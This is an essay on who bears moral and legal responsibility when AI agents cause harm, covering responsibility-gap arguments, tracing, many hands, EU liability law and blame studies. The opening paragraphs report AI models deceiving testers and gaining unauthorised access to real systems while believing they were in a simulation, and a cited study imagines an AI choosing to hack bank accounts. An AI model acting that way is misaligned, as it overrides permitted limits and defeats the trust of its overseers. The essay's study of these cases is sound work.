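Anthropic didn't design the test, but it trained the model. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. By October it was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more episodes, in tests built by a different partner, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Those instructions are a better excuse than Mythos 5 had in the institute's test. An unusual test might explain one episode, but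 the repetition makes training a more likely part of the cause. Only Anthropic can examine that training in full, so it owes an explanation that the institute can't give.

### Whether a share for AI lets people off

Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker who objects to describing AI systems as "going rogue". He says the agents in the Anthropic case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." That is less true of the institute's test, where nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. But his worry is reasonable, because describing a machine as rogue leaves out the people who developed and tested it.

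If Kaiserman is right that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, holding the AI system partly responsible doesn't make anyone else less responsible. An unexpected act by the system might still make the people who set it up less responsible, as the relit fuse did for the bomber, but this depends on how far the act was a normal result of the set-up, not on whether the system is a moral agent. The July incident changed what counts as a normal result, so a tester who gave a similar model the same freedom today could hardly call the result unexpected.

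Compensation is different because it has to be divided. Suppose the law made the benefits agency's AI agent a legal person with $5,000 in its own account, and made it liable in the agency's place. The family could then collect only $5,000 of its $100,000 loss, and the agency would have an incentive to keep the account small. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back. If an AI agent has a known operator, the agent's liability would have to be added to the operator's. The case for holding the agent alone liable is strongest when its owner is dead, which is the example Leibo and colleagues begin with.

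## The argument that no one is responsible for what AI does

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be no human who is responsible for what it does. If the AI agent can't be responsible for a wrongful stop either, then possibly no one is. With an ordinary machine, responsibility depends on whether it worked as its maker said it would. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users know from the instructions, written or unwritten, what to expect, and that gives them control.

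Matthias then imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had been changing its own settings while it ran. The delay isn't a defect either, since a system that learns this way has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does.

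Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about the people behind autonomous weapons, having ruled out the weapons themselves because nobody can punish them. If a weapon commits a war crime, its designers could not have predicted the act, and its commander gave no order that picked out the victims. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI system's own behavior caused the harm.
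2. The system is not a moral agent, so it is not responsible.
3. No human had enough control over that behavior, or could have foreseen it well enough.
4. Nobody is responsible for a harm without enough control and foresight.
5. So no one is responsible for the harm.

Both philosophers also think such a gap is bad. Sparrow treats it as a reason not to use the weapons. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

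Strasser, who treats machines as partial moral agents, rejects the second premise. Most other critics accept it and look for the mistake elsewhere.

### How much control people have

Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict how often a machine will go wrong. He says in a footnote that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best is no guarantee against errors, and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question." This may be the weakest step in his argument. We hold a drunk driver responsible even though he didn't know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone. Similarly, the benefits agency can expect about six of the day's 300 proposals to be wrong without knowing which ones.

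Johannes Himmelreich makes this kind of reply about weapons. As Oimann and Tollon summarise his view in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, a commander may have no control over a particular harm but still controls the risk of it. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command distributes responsibility for what the weapons do.

A defender of the gap can answer that some risks are worth taking. Suppose the agency had tested the AI agent thoroughly and given its caseworkers 20 minutes per file, and one error still got through in a year. Perhaps nobody would be to blame. But the same could happen in an office with no AI at all. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. No one is responsible, and society bears the loss. An error that nobody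 could have prevented therefore shows that AI creates a gap only if someone would have been responsible for it had a human been doing the machine's job.

Matthias also doubts that human supervision can solve the problem. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If every such machine came with an expert to check it, he says, nobody would need the machine. He thinks supervision is also impossible when the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast, and sometimes for economic reasons. The benefits agency's caseworker is a supervisor of sorts, but she has only 96 seconds per file. If the agency limited her time to save money, it is odd to count that decision as evidence that the agency lacked control.

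Many current AI agents also differ from the elevator because their developers fix the model before release and can test the same model that customers will use. Developers can therefore foresee more than Matthias's manufacturer could, though they still can't predict everything the model will do by inspecting it.

### When many people are responsible

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects the premise that responsibility always requires control and foresight. He thinks that people who contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against are responsible in the sense of being answerable for it, even if they did nothing wrong. When a self-driving car kills someone, the people answerable may include the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and safety consultants, as well as the user. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance".

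The number of people involved is also a problem. Nobody has the means to hold them all to account, and singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. The family that lost its home could spend years writing to everyone who worked on the model.

Kiener treats answerability as all-or-nothing, but he allows that the duty to answer can be stronger for some people than for others, and that it may be right to approach the most responsible first. This seems to partly resolve his dilemma. The family could start with the agency and go to the developer only if the agency's answer implicated it. They would need some idea of who was more responsible, but a rough ranking would probably be enough.

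Someone could also volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Kiener thinks that by volunteering, a person gives others permission to hold them answerable, so it is no longer unjust to single them out. The agency's director could promise in advance to answer to every family whose payments stop by mistake. This could work well for explanations and compensation, but it works less well for blame, because promising to take the blame for something doesn't make a person guilty of it.

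The obvious objection to Kiener is that Sparrow wants someone to blame for a war crime, and explanations are no substitute, however many there are. Kiener replies that if a fair system for getting answers exists, it is unclear why anyone would still need blame, except where the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is a reasonable challenge, but it partly shifts the question from whether anyone is to blame to whether blame is needed. He has made a good case that there is no gap in answerability, but there could still be one in blameworthiness.

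### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but thinks we needn't worry much about them. In his view, they arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. An engineer who skips an important test is still to blame for the harm that follows, however autonomous the machine is, so engineers still have a reason to be careful.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this position contradicts itself. He argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity has to bother somebody to be a calamity. If it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it is bad to be unable to. Königs could grant all of this and still say that the problem is small. At one point Champagne himself claims only that the gap is at least a problem in the way the mind–body problem is one, and that would hardly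 justify banning anything.

His other objection is more substantial. Königs wants engineers to do more to foresee and limit harm, but Champagne thinks nobody can do this for a truly autonomous robot. In his view, once such a robot is loose, it makes no difference whether Disney or the Taliban built it. With today's AI agents, how a developer builds a model matters a great deal. Claude Mythos 5's successor, for example, tried to deliver malicious code far less often than Mythos 5 did. Champagne could say that these models are not autonomous in his sense, and he does think that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. But then the responsibility gap he describes would arise only with future machines and would have little bearing on the benefits agency.

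He also compares an autonomous weapon to the revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that can choose their own direction, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we would not, but if a police chief did hand them out and a bullet killed a bystander, most people would blame the chief.

John Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In 2016, he had worried about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm done by a machine but nobody deserves it. In 2022, he turned to tragic choices, where every option sacrifices something important, as when two patients need the only ventilator. Whoever decides may carry guilt and blame for years, even after choosing as well as possible. Leaving the choice to a machine can spare people that guilt and blame.

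This idea is humane, but it applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. The wrongful stop was not a tragic choice, because the family still qualified and there was a right answer under the law. Deciding whose claim to check first when there are too few caseworkers is closer to one. A machine could relieve the caseworker of that choice, but doing so would not excuse whoever left the office understaffed.

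Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps arise but denies that AI introduced the problem. She draws on philosophers who doubt that anyone ever truly deserves blame, and on evidence that blaming people does harm. If these philosophers are right, the benefits office had a responsibility gap before it bought any software. A serious objection to this view is that it also means a caseworker who knowingly ruined a family out of spite would not deserve blame.

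### Being responsible and holding responsible

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He thinks responsibility consists of several practices, including demanding answers and holding people to account, and that these practices are flexible enough to adapt to new technology. He follows the philosopher Peter Strawson. On Strawson's 1962 view, as Oimann and Tollon present it, being responsible depends on our practices of holding one another responsible, through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Most philosophers had explained it the other way round, assuming that we should resent someone's conduct only if they are responsible for it.

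Oimann and Tollon think this old disagreement lies behind the new one. They sorted seven authors by whether they put being responsible or holding someone responsible first. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who put being responsible first, believe in the responsibility gap, while Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, who put holding someone responsible first, don't. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who put holding someone responsible first and still believed in a gap.

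The diagnosis explains why Sparrow and Tigard address different questions. Sparrow looks for a human with enough control, while Tigard looks at how people respond when a machine causes harm, and finds that they demand answers. But three of the seven, including Himmelreich, put being responsible first and still reject or doubt the gap. Himmelreich and Sparrow disagree about how much control a commander has, and that disagreement doesn't depend on Strawson.

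The view that being responsible depends on being held responsible has a well-known difficulty, since small children would not become responsible if everyone began blaming them. Defenders usually add that the reaction must be fitting. Suppose the public blames the caseworker because her name is on the approval. Whether that is fitting depends on what she could have known and done in 96 seconds, which Sparrow would ask too.

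### What grading changes

The gap argument's premise is that no human had *enough* control or foresight, but several people could still have had some. Suppose we could score responsibility from 0 to 1, and blame was appropriate only above 0.5. If the agency scored 0.4, the developer 0.3 and the caseworker 0.2, all three would be partly responsible, but none would deserve blame. Adding the scores and looking for someone to take the 0.9 would be the pie fallacy. If blame has no threshold and gets weaker as responsibility does, all three would deserve a little.

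A complete responsibility gap is much harder to produce. On Kaiserman's account, every human involved would have to completely lack at least one of causal contribution, freedom and foresight. An agency that knows the error rate and sets the workload has some of each. Even Roff, who agrees with Sparrow about weapons, accepts that programmers may be partly responsible if they fail to take due care.

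Some responsibility may still be missing. An official who stopped the family's payments alone, after a careless look at the file, might have scored 0.8. If the agency replaces that official with an AI agent and several people who are each slightly responsible, the family suffers the same loss, but nobody's conduct seems bad enough to account for it. Defenders of the gap could fairly say that this was their worry all along, though "shortfall" would be a better word.

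A threshold would also be easy to exploit. An organization could divide the work so that one employee knows the error rate, another sets the quota and a third approves the files, and none of them has both much knowledge and much control. The best candidate for blame would then be whoever divided the work that way, if they did so knowingly.

### Gaps in committees

Dividing a decision can seem to leave no one responsible, even when everyone involved is human and well informed. When the three officials voted separately on recovery and notice, the majority votes stopped a payment that two of them wanted to continue. If the law also requires recent evidence, the same procedure can stop a payment that all three think should continue.

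| | Recovered? | Proper notice? | Recent evidence? | Should the payment stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second official | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third official | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) gives an example with the same structure, in which a committee invites a job candidate whom every member would have turned down. Philip Pettit argues that no member is responsible in such cases.

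Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, disagree. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if her act helped to cause it and she had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Each official could have voted "no" on every condition, so all three are responsible. This assumes that voting against one's own beliefs is acceptable. Perhaps it is on a hiring committee, but an official who must report legal findings honestly can't vote that way, and in her case Pettit's conclusion looks better. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that allowing tactical voting removes the gap from this procedure and from others where each criterion can count in only one direction, but that some procedures have gaps even when members may vote as they like.

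Braham and van Hees also describe a second problem, which they call fragmentation. In their example, three members of an economics department each vote for a different job candidate. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, Charlie is an econometrician, and Ben and Charlie are men. One of the three members, the chair, votes for Ben, and his vote breaks the tie, so Ben is hired. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, since she could have voted for Charlie. She isn't responsible for its hiring a man, because voting for Alice was the best way to prevent that. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for its hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for everything about the result.

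They prove that if a procedure never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one person can force any outcome. The proof takes the smallest group that can force some outcome and supposes that it has more than one member. One member pushes for a second outcome, while everyone outside the group pushes for a third. If the procedure has neither gaps nor fragmentation, whoever wins such a contest can always force their outcome. The outsiders can't win, because the group can force its own outcome against them, and neither can the rest of the group, because then a smaller group would have been enough. So the lone member wins, and a further step shows that she could have forced the original outcome by herself. The smallest group therefore has only one member, and since two people can't force different outcomes, the same person can force them all.

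The theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. If the agency can only stop or continue a payment, the result has just one feature to be responsible for, so responsibility cannot fragment. If officials can also halve the payment, the theorem applies, but it shows only that some pattern of votes would produce a gap or fragmentation, and such patterns may be rare.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps, which could let guilty managers off. Fragmentation also causes problems, because people can argue about whose part of the outcome was worse, and it seems unfair when members had equal influence. But it looks fairly harmless in a chain like the one at the benefits agency. The developer can be responsible for the misreading of the medical report and the agency for the hurried check, and few people would want them to be responsible for exactly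 the same things.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer another way to deal with gaps. They start from a stricter test, on which an agent is responsible for a harm only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides whether to dump its waste, then factory B decides after seeing what A did. If both dump, neither is responsible by this test. A couldn't have guaranteed the fish's survival, because B might have dumped anyway. B couldn't have saved the fish either, because A had already dumped enough to kill them.

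But A could have prevented the gap by holding back. B would then have had the power to save the fish, and would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. They also give an example from academic conferences. If a reviewer ignores a paper, the reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but if nobody assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for there being no one to hold responsible. The manager who divided the agency's work so that nobody had both knowledge and control is in much the same position as the chair.

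There can be gaps at the second order too, and one can then look for someone responsible for those. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in sequence, and the harm was avoidable at the start, someone is responsible at order n or lower. It is hard to determine in advance whether a lower order will always be enough. For order d the problem is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each additional order moves it two levels up a standard ranking of computational difficulty.

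The test does not depend on what a person could reasonably have noticed. A single caseworker who decides last can always prevent a wrongful stop by rejecting the proposal, so she is responsible at the first order for every wrongful stop she approves. The agency can therefore prevent any gap by requiring her approval, even if it gives her no time to read the file.

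## What developers and operators answer for

Anyone who looks only at the last decision will blame the caseworker for every wrongful stop, because she could have rejected the proposal. The people who gave her 96 seconds per file made their choices months earlier, had never heard of the family, and couldn't have stepped in that afternoon. To hold them responsible for the lost home, we have to connect it to something they did while they still had control and could foresee what might happen.

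### Responsibility through an earlier choice

Philosophers call this connection tracing. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe Dan, who gets drunk at a surprise party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home because his reflexes are too slow to avoid it. But he controlled whether he got drunk, and he knew, or should have known, what alcohol does to driving. Tracing his responsibility back to that earlier choice requires both control and foresight. If someone had spiked his juice, there would be no such choice to trace back to.

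Suppose the agency's director sets the quota of 300 files in January, and the family loses its payments in June. She clearly had control when she set the quota, but it is less clear what she had to foresee.

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many cases where tracing looks right fail the knowledge condition. One of his examples is Jeff, who at 15 turns himself into a jerk because he thinks girls like jerks. Decades later, as a middle manager, he cruelly lays off some long-time employees. We blame him, but Vargas thinks that Jeff can no longer help being a jerk and that no 15-year-old could have foreseen the layoffs. So we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

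Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has really lost control, since even jerks can usually restrain themselves. Their main reply is that Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. At 15, Jeff couldn't have foreseen firing those employees on that day, or perhaps firing anyone, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They think this is enough to make him responsible. Likewise, the director didn't need to foresee this family's eviction in June, only that hurried reviews would let some wrongful stops through and that people who live on benefits may not be able to pay their rent without them.

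The description can't be too broad either, because anyone who starts anything can foresee that something may go wrong. Suppose the AI agent had instead posted the family's address to a violent ex-husband. The director could not have foreseen that just from knowing that 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong. Knowing about a general risk seems to be enough when the risk is of the kind of harm that happened and gave her a reason to choose differently.

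Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) responds to Matt King, who says that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* (Tiffany 2025) denies that culpability passes from an earlier act to a later one. The dispute matters if two directors set the same quota and, by bad luck, only one director's quota leads to a family's eviction. If culpability doesn't transfer, the two may be equally to blame. But all these views focus on what the directors did in January.

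### What the developer knew and passed on

The developer's main choices are how to train the model, what to test, whether to release it and what to tell customers. The memo in the caseworker's inbox shows why the last choice matters. It warned that the AI agent gets 10% of proposals wrong when an illness comes and goes. Suppose the developer had found that figure in testing, and that 30 of the day's 300 files involve such an illness. Those 30 files would then contain about three of the day's six errors. An agency that knew this could have the caseworker spend eight minutes on each of them and 53 seconds on each of the others. An agency that knew only the 2% average couldn't tell her which files need more time. A developer that withholds the figure therefore reduces the agency's control as well as its knowledge, and is more responsible for the errors that follow.

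A developer that never ran the test foresaw less, but that doesn't excuse it, because its ignorance came from its own choice not to find out. If such ignorance were an excuse, developers could reduce their responsibility by being less careful.

Thorough testing and a plain warning reduce the developer's blame because they fulfill much of its duty to customers, even though the developer ends up knowing more about the risk. If an agency ignores the warning, the developer may also have contributed less to the harm. A warning on page 60 of the manual does little to reduce that blame if the sales team has promised that one person can review 300 files a day. The developer's responsibility can also grow after the sale. If it learns that agencies allow 96 seconds per file and keeps supplying the model on the same terms, it is making a new choice with better foresight of the harm.

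### What the operator set up

The agency decides what the agent is for. It could have used the agent only to grant benefits, so that most mistakes would cost the agency money rather than leave a family without its home. The agency also writes the instructions, and "propose a stop only if the evidence of recovery is clear" will presumably produce fewer wrongful stops than "find savings". Finally, it decides what can happen as a result of the agent's proposals. If an approved stop took effect only after 30 days, the family would have time to object.

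At the VA's national average of about 21 minutes per claim, checking the daily quota of 300 files would take 13 caseworkers. An agency that can't afford 13 can send fewer files to the agent. Suppose it employs one caseworker, who catches four of the six wrong proposals each day. Over 250 working days, 500 wrongful stops would still get through. If the director has seen that figure and keeps the quota, she can hardly say she didn't foresee this kind of harm.

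Foreseeing 500 wrongful stops makes the agency responsible for them, but it may not make the agency blameworthy. Human staff also make mistakes, and if the old system wrongly stopped 800 payments a year, switching to the agent was an improvement, though the agency would still have to explain why it didn't spend some of the savings on longer reviews. *The risks of autonomous machines* similarly holds that harm by machines in general can be blameless, and that when it isn't, the blame is indirect and can fall on designers, manufacturers or regulators. On this view, it matters most whether people built the machine to have a morally acceptable level of risk.

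The agency is less responsible if the developer misled it or if the legislature set both the budget and the deadline, and more responsible if its own staff warned it, as the district director in Philadelphia warned the head of the VA office there.

### Many hands

"The agency" and "the developer" each refer to many people. In a large organisation, many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, so it is hard to say that any one of them is responsible. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming the person at the top or blaming the whole group, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. Helen Nissenbaum later included many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing. *Bad, mad, and cooked* lists the other three as bugs, blaming the computer, and owning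 software without being liable for it.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks we can find more responsible individuals than people suppose if we stop accepting certain excuses:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one official, it excuses the replacement too, and so on until nobody is responsible.
- "I didn't know." An executive need not have foreseen what a particular subordinate would do. It is enough that she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.
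- "I had no choice." This usually means that someone else chose the options. An official whose budget is fixed can still say which files will go unchecked, and we can judge her on the options she had.

Even so, Thompson thinks the faults we find this way often seem small compared with the harm. Neither the analyst who rounded off an error rate nor the manager who forgot to pass on a complaint did anything as bad as making 500 families poorer. He proposes giving specific people the job of watching how the organisation works and changing it, or recommending changes, before the next failure. If they neglect that job, we will know whom to blame. He admits it is ironic to add more people to a problem of many hands.

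These overseers need to be independent enough to criticise and close enough to the work to know what is going on, and Thompson recognises that these two needs can conflict. They also need some power. If the agency's "responsible AI officer" can't see the error figures or get anyone to reconsider the quota, the officer's main role will be to resign when something goes wrong.

An inquiry can also go wrong by naming nobody. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it had serious drawbacks. To learn what is wrong with an organisation's structure, investigators have to distinguish structural faults from the mistakes of the people who worked there.

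### Answering without being at fault

Suppose everyone did their job well. The developer tested thoroughly and the caseworker had 20 minutes, but one wrongful stop still got through. Several philosophers think someone still owes the family something. The obvious worry is that this makes that person a scapegoat, who has to bear blame that belongs to others or to nobody.

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) starts with a family dinner where a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had not understood something about being parents. Goetze explains this by moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Developers are entangled with their models because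 they choose the training data, set the rewards and decide when training is done. So they should apologise for the harm a model does, explain it and change the system, even if they are not to blame. An earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021), separates three ways of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. The developer could do the last two without the first.

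An engineer who apologises and repairs the model is not really a scapegoat, since nobody is punishing her. But Goetze also thinks the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. A young engineer who is proud of the model would then owe the family more than the executive who sold it but doesn't see his job as central to who he is. That seems backwards, and it would be better to tie the strength of the duty to how much each of them shaped what the model does and how it is used.

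Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a senior person accepts responsibility in advance. She gets the prestige of the office and in return gives up some freedom, since a machine will partly determine her future. Someone who agreed to this has less to complain about than someone the agency picked to blame afterwards. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, so blaming a director who did nothing wrong is still scapegoating. The exchange makes more sense if she accepts a duty to resign instead of accepting blame.

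For Kiener, a volunteer takes on only a duty to answer. Volunteering works somewhat like making a promise, and the director could do it before or after the harm. The director would then owe the family an explanation, rather than giving one as a favor. Only someone involved in building or using the system could meaningfully volunteer, because an apology from an unconnected official would be empty. The scapegoat problem returns if the volunteering isn't genuine. A caseworker whose manager suggests that she "own" the mistake is under pressure to protect the manager. The agency could avoid this by making the duty to answer part of the director's job.

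Kiener's more recent view doesn't require anyone to volunteer. It builds on an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child by bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, yet it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, turns the example into the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true. He resolves it by proposing a duty to answer for harms that one helped cause and had a duty to guard against. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require fault.

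The argument for this uses Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't vanish when we fail to do what it favors. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologize. The driver took every precaution, but they were meant to keep people like this child alive. Kiener thinks the next best thing he can do is face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he had been careful.

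David Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. One could also say that the driver owes the parents only kindness, as a witness might. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. It does explain why the driver's silence would be worse than a witness's.

Strict answerability applies to the developer's engineers, the agency's managers and the caseworker alike, so it doesn't single out a scapegoat on its own. Investigators could still question only the caseworker, but she could truthfully answer that she had 96 seconds, or that she had 20 minutes and the medical report was ambiguous. The first answer would lead them to whoever set the quota. Investigators who only want a culprit could ignore what she says and question no one else.

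### Duties under European law

The law often makes people pay without proof that they did anything wrong. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, identify three grounds for liability: being at fault, being able to prevent the harm, and benefiting from the activity that caused it. At the benefits agency, the developer collects a fee and the agency saves on salaries, so both benefit even when neither is at fault.

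The EU's revised Product Liability Directive relies mainly on the second ground. It applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

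If a defective AI system injures someone, a third party's contributing mistake, such as a reviewer's carelessness, does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, though the developer may be able to recover some of the money from others. The developer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense resembles Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines, but it wouldn't protect a developer that failed to run an available test.

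The directive would do little for the family, however. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, and lost benefits and an eviction are mostly financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so a claim against the agency would depend largely on national law.

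The AI Act gives operators duties of their own. It treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant or revoke essential benefits. The agency would have to follow the developer's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and suspend it and report the problem if it appears dangerous. It would also have to tell claimants that it uses such a system. If the agency decided benefits with a general-purpose system that nobody had sold for high-risk uses, it would take on the developer's legal duties too. The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

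Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can also require the operator to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The operator owes this explanation even if it was not at fault, which is close to what Kiener calls strict answerability.

### When the operator can't explain

The operator may not be able to give that explanation. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty often lacks the evidence. Companies typically log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the settings that shaped the result. The supplier may also update the model, so a system the agency tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

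Suppose the family appeals eight months after the wrongful stop. The agency still has the medical report and the agent's proposal, but it doesn't know which version of the model misread the report. When the agency runs the file again, the current version gets the answer right. The agency can't tell whether the developer fixed a fault, someone changed the instructions, or the agent makes this mistake occasionally. The AI Act requires operators to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, so after eight months they may be gone. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that when nobody understands how a system reached a conclusion, a human intermediary can't justify the result and can at best explain why and how people used the system.

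Tracing applies here too. If the agency bought the system without asking for version records, its inability to explain the decision comes from that purchase and is a poor excuse. But a small agency may have had little bargaining power against a large developer, in which case the developer bears more of the responsibility for the missing records.

Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could assume everyone involved is liable unless they show that they owed no duty of care. That would give each of them a reason to keep records, but Custers and colleagues concede that it might also discourage innovation. They would also allow partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to solve it. A caseworker who notices that the agent keeps misreading illnesses that come and go can't retrain the model, but she can tell the agency, and the agency can tell the developer.

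## How people assign blame between humans and AI

Other people will decide whom to blame for the wrongful stop, whoever is responsible for it. The family may sue, a manager may discipline the caseworker, and she may feel guilty. Experiments can measure these reactions, but they can't show who is responsible, because a jury can blame someone who did nothing wrong. Even on views like Strawson's, the blame has to be fitting, and ratings don't measure whether it is. The reactions still matter because courts partly rely on common sense about causes, and a reviewer who expects blame may check files differently from one who expects none.

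### A user, an AI system and a developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In other versions, Brown orders the hack, or the system sets its own goal after he mentions that he needs money for a political campaign. Two more versions add a developer, who either released the system despite worrying test results or never tested it properly. Between 52 and 81 people rated each version below. They scored each party separately from 0 to 100, so the scores didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

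| Average blame | Brown | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 87 | 47 | |
| Brown sets the goal, AI chooses the hack | 50 | 74 | |
| AI chooses both goal and hack | 49 | 73 | |
| Brown orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the AI system chose the hack, it got more of the blame and Brown got less. Letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. People seem to look for whoever chose the wrongful act, which roughly fits the control condition. But they also judge humans more harshly than machines for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system asked for money and Brown decided to hack the banks, his blame was 94 and the system's was 26. Brown was thus blamed 20 points more than the system for choosing the hack, and 24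 points more for asking for money.

Adding a careless developer reduced Brown's blame from 50 to 36, even though in this version he also left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The system's score didn't change significantly. Participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame, as in the pie fallacy, since the total rose from about 123 to 187. A second guilty human seems to have made the first look less guilty. When Brown had ordered the hack himself, the developer's carelessness didn't reduce his blame.

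In the last study, the story described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame fell to 28, although he had done nothing differently. The benefits agency might likewise receive less blame if its lawyer described its software as several separate parts. Both comparisons need some caution, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups separately, and the later participants were on average about eight years older.

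Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, also found that the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and the military. Unlike Carro and Lagnado, they found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, and it made no difference whether this was a human or a machine. So it isn't settled whether people generally blame machines less than humans.

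### Blaming the person who was supposed to check

Unlike Brown's story, the one used in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* includes a person whose job is to review the AI system's work. Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults to assign responsibility for a legal decision that turned out badly. In the first version of the story, the AI system only found and organised documents. In the second, it wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could revise or reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. On a seven-point scale, the responsibility assigned to the reviewer fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 across the three versions, while the AI system's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8.

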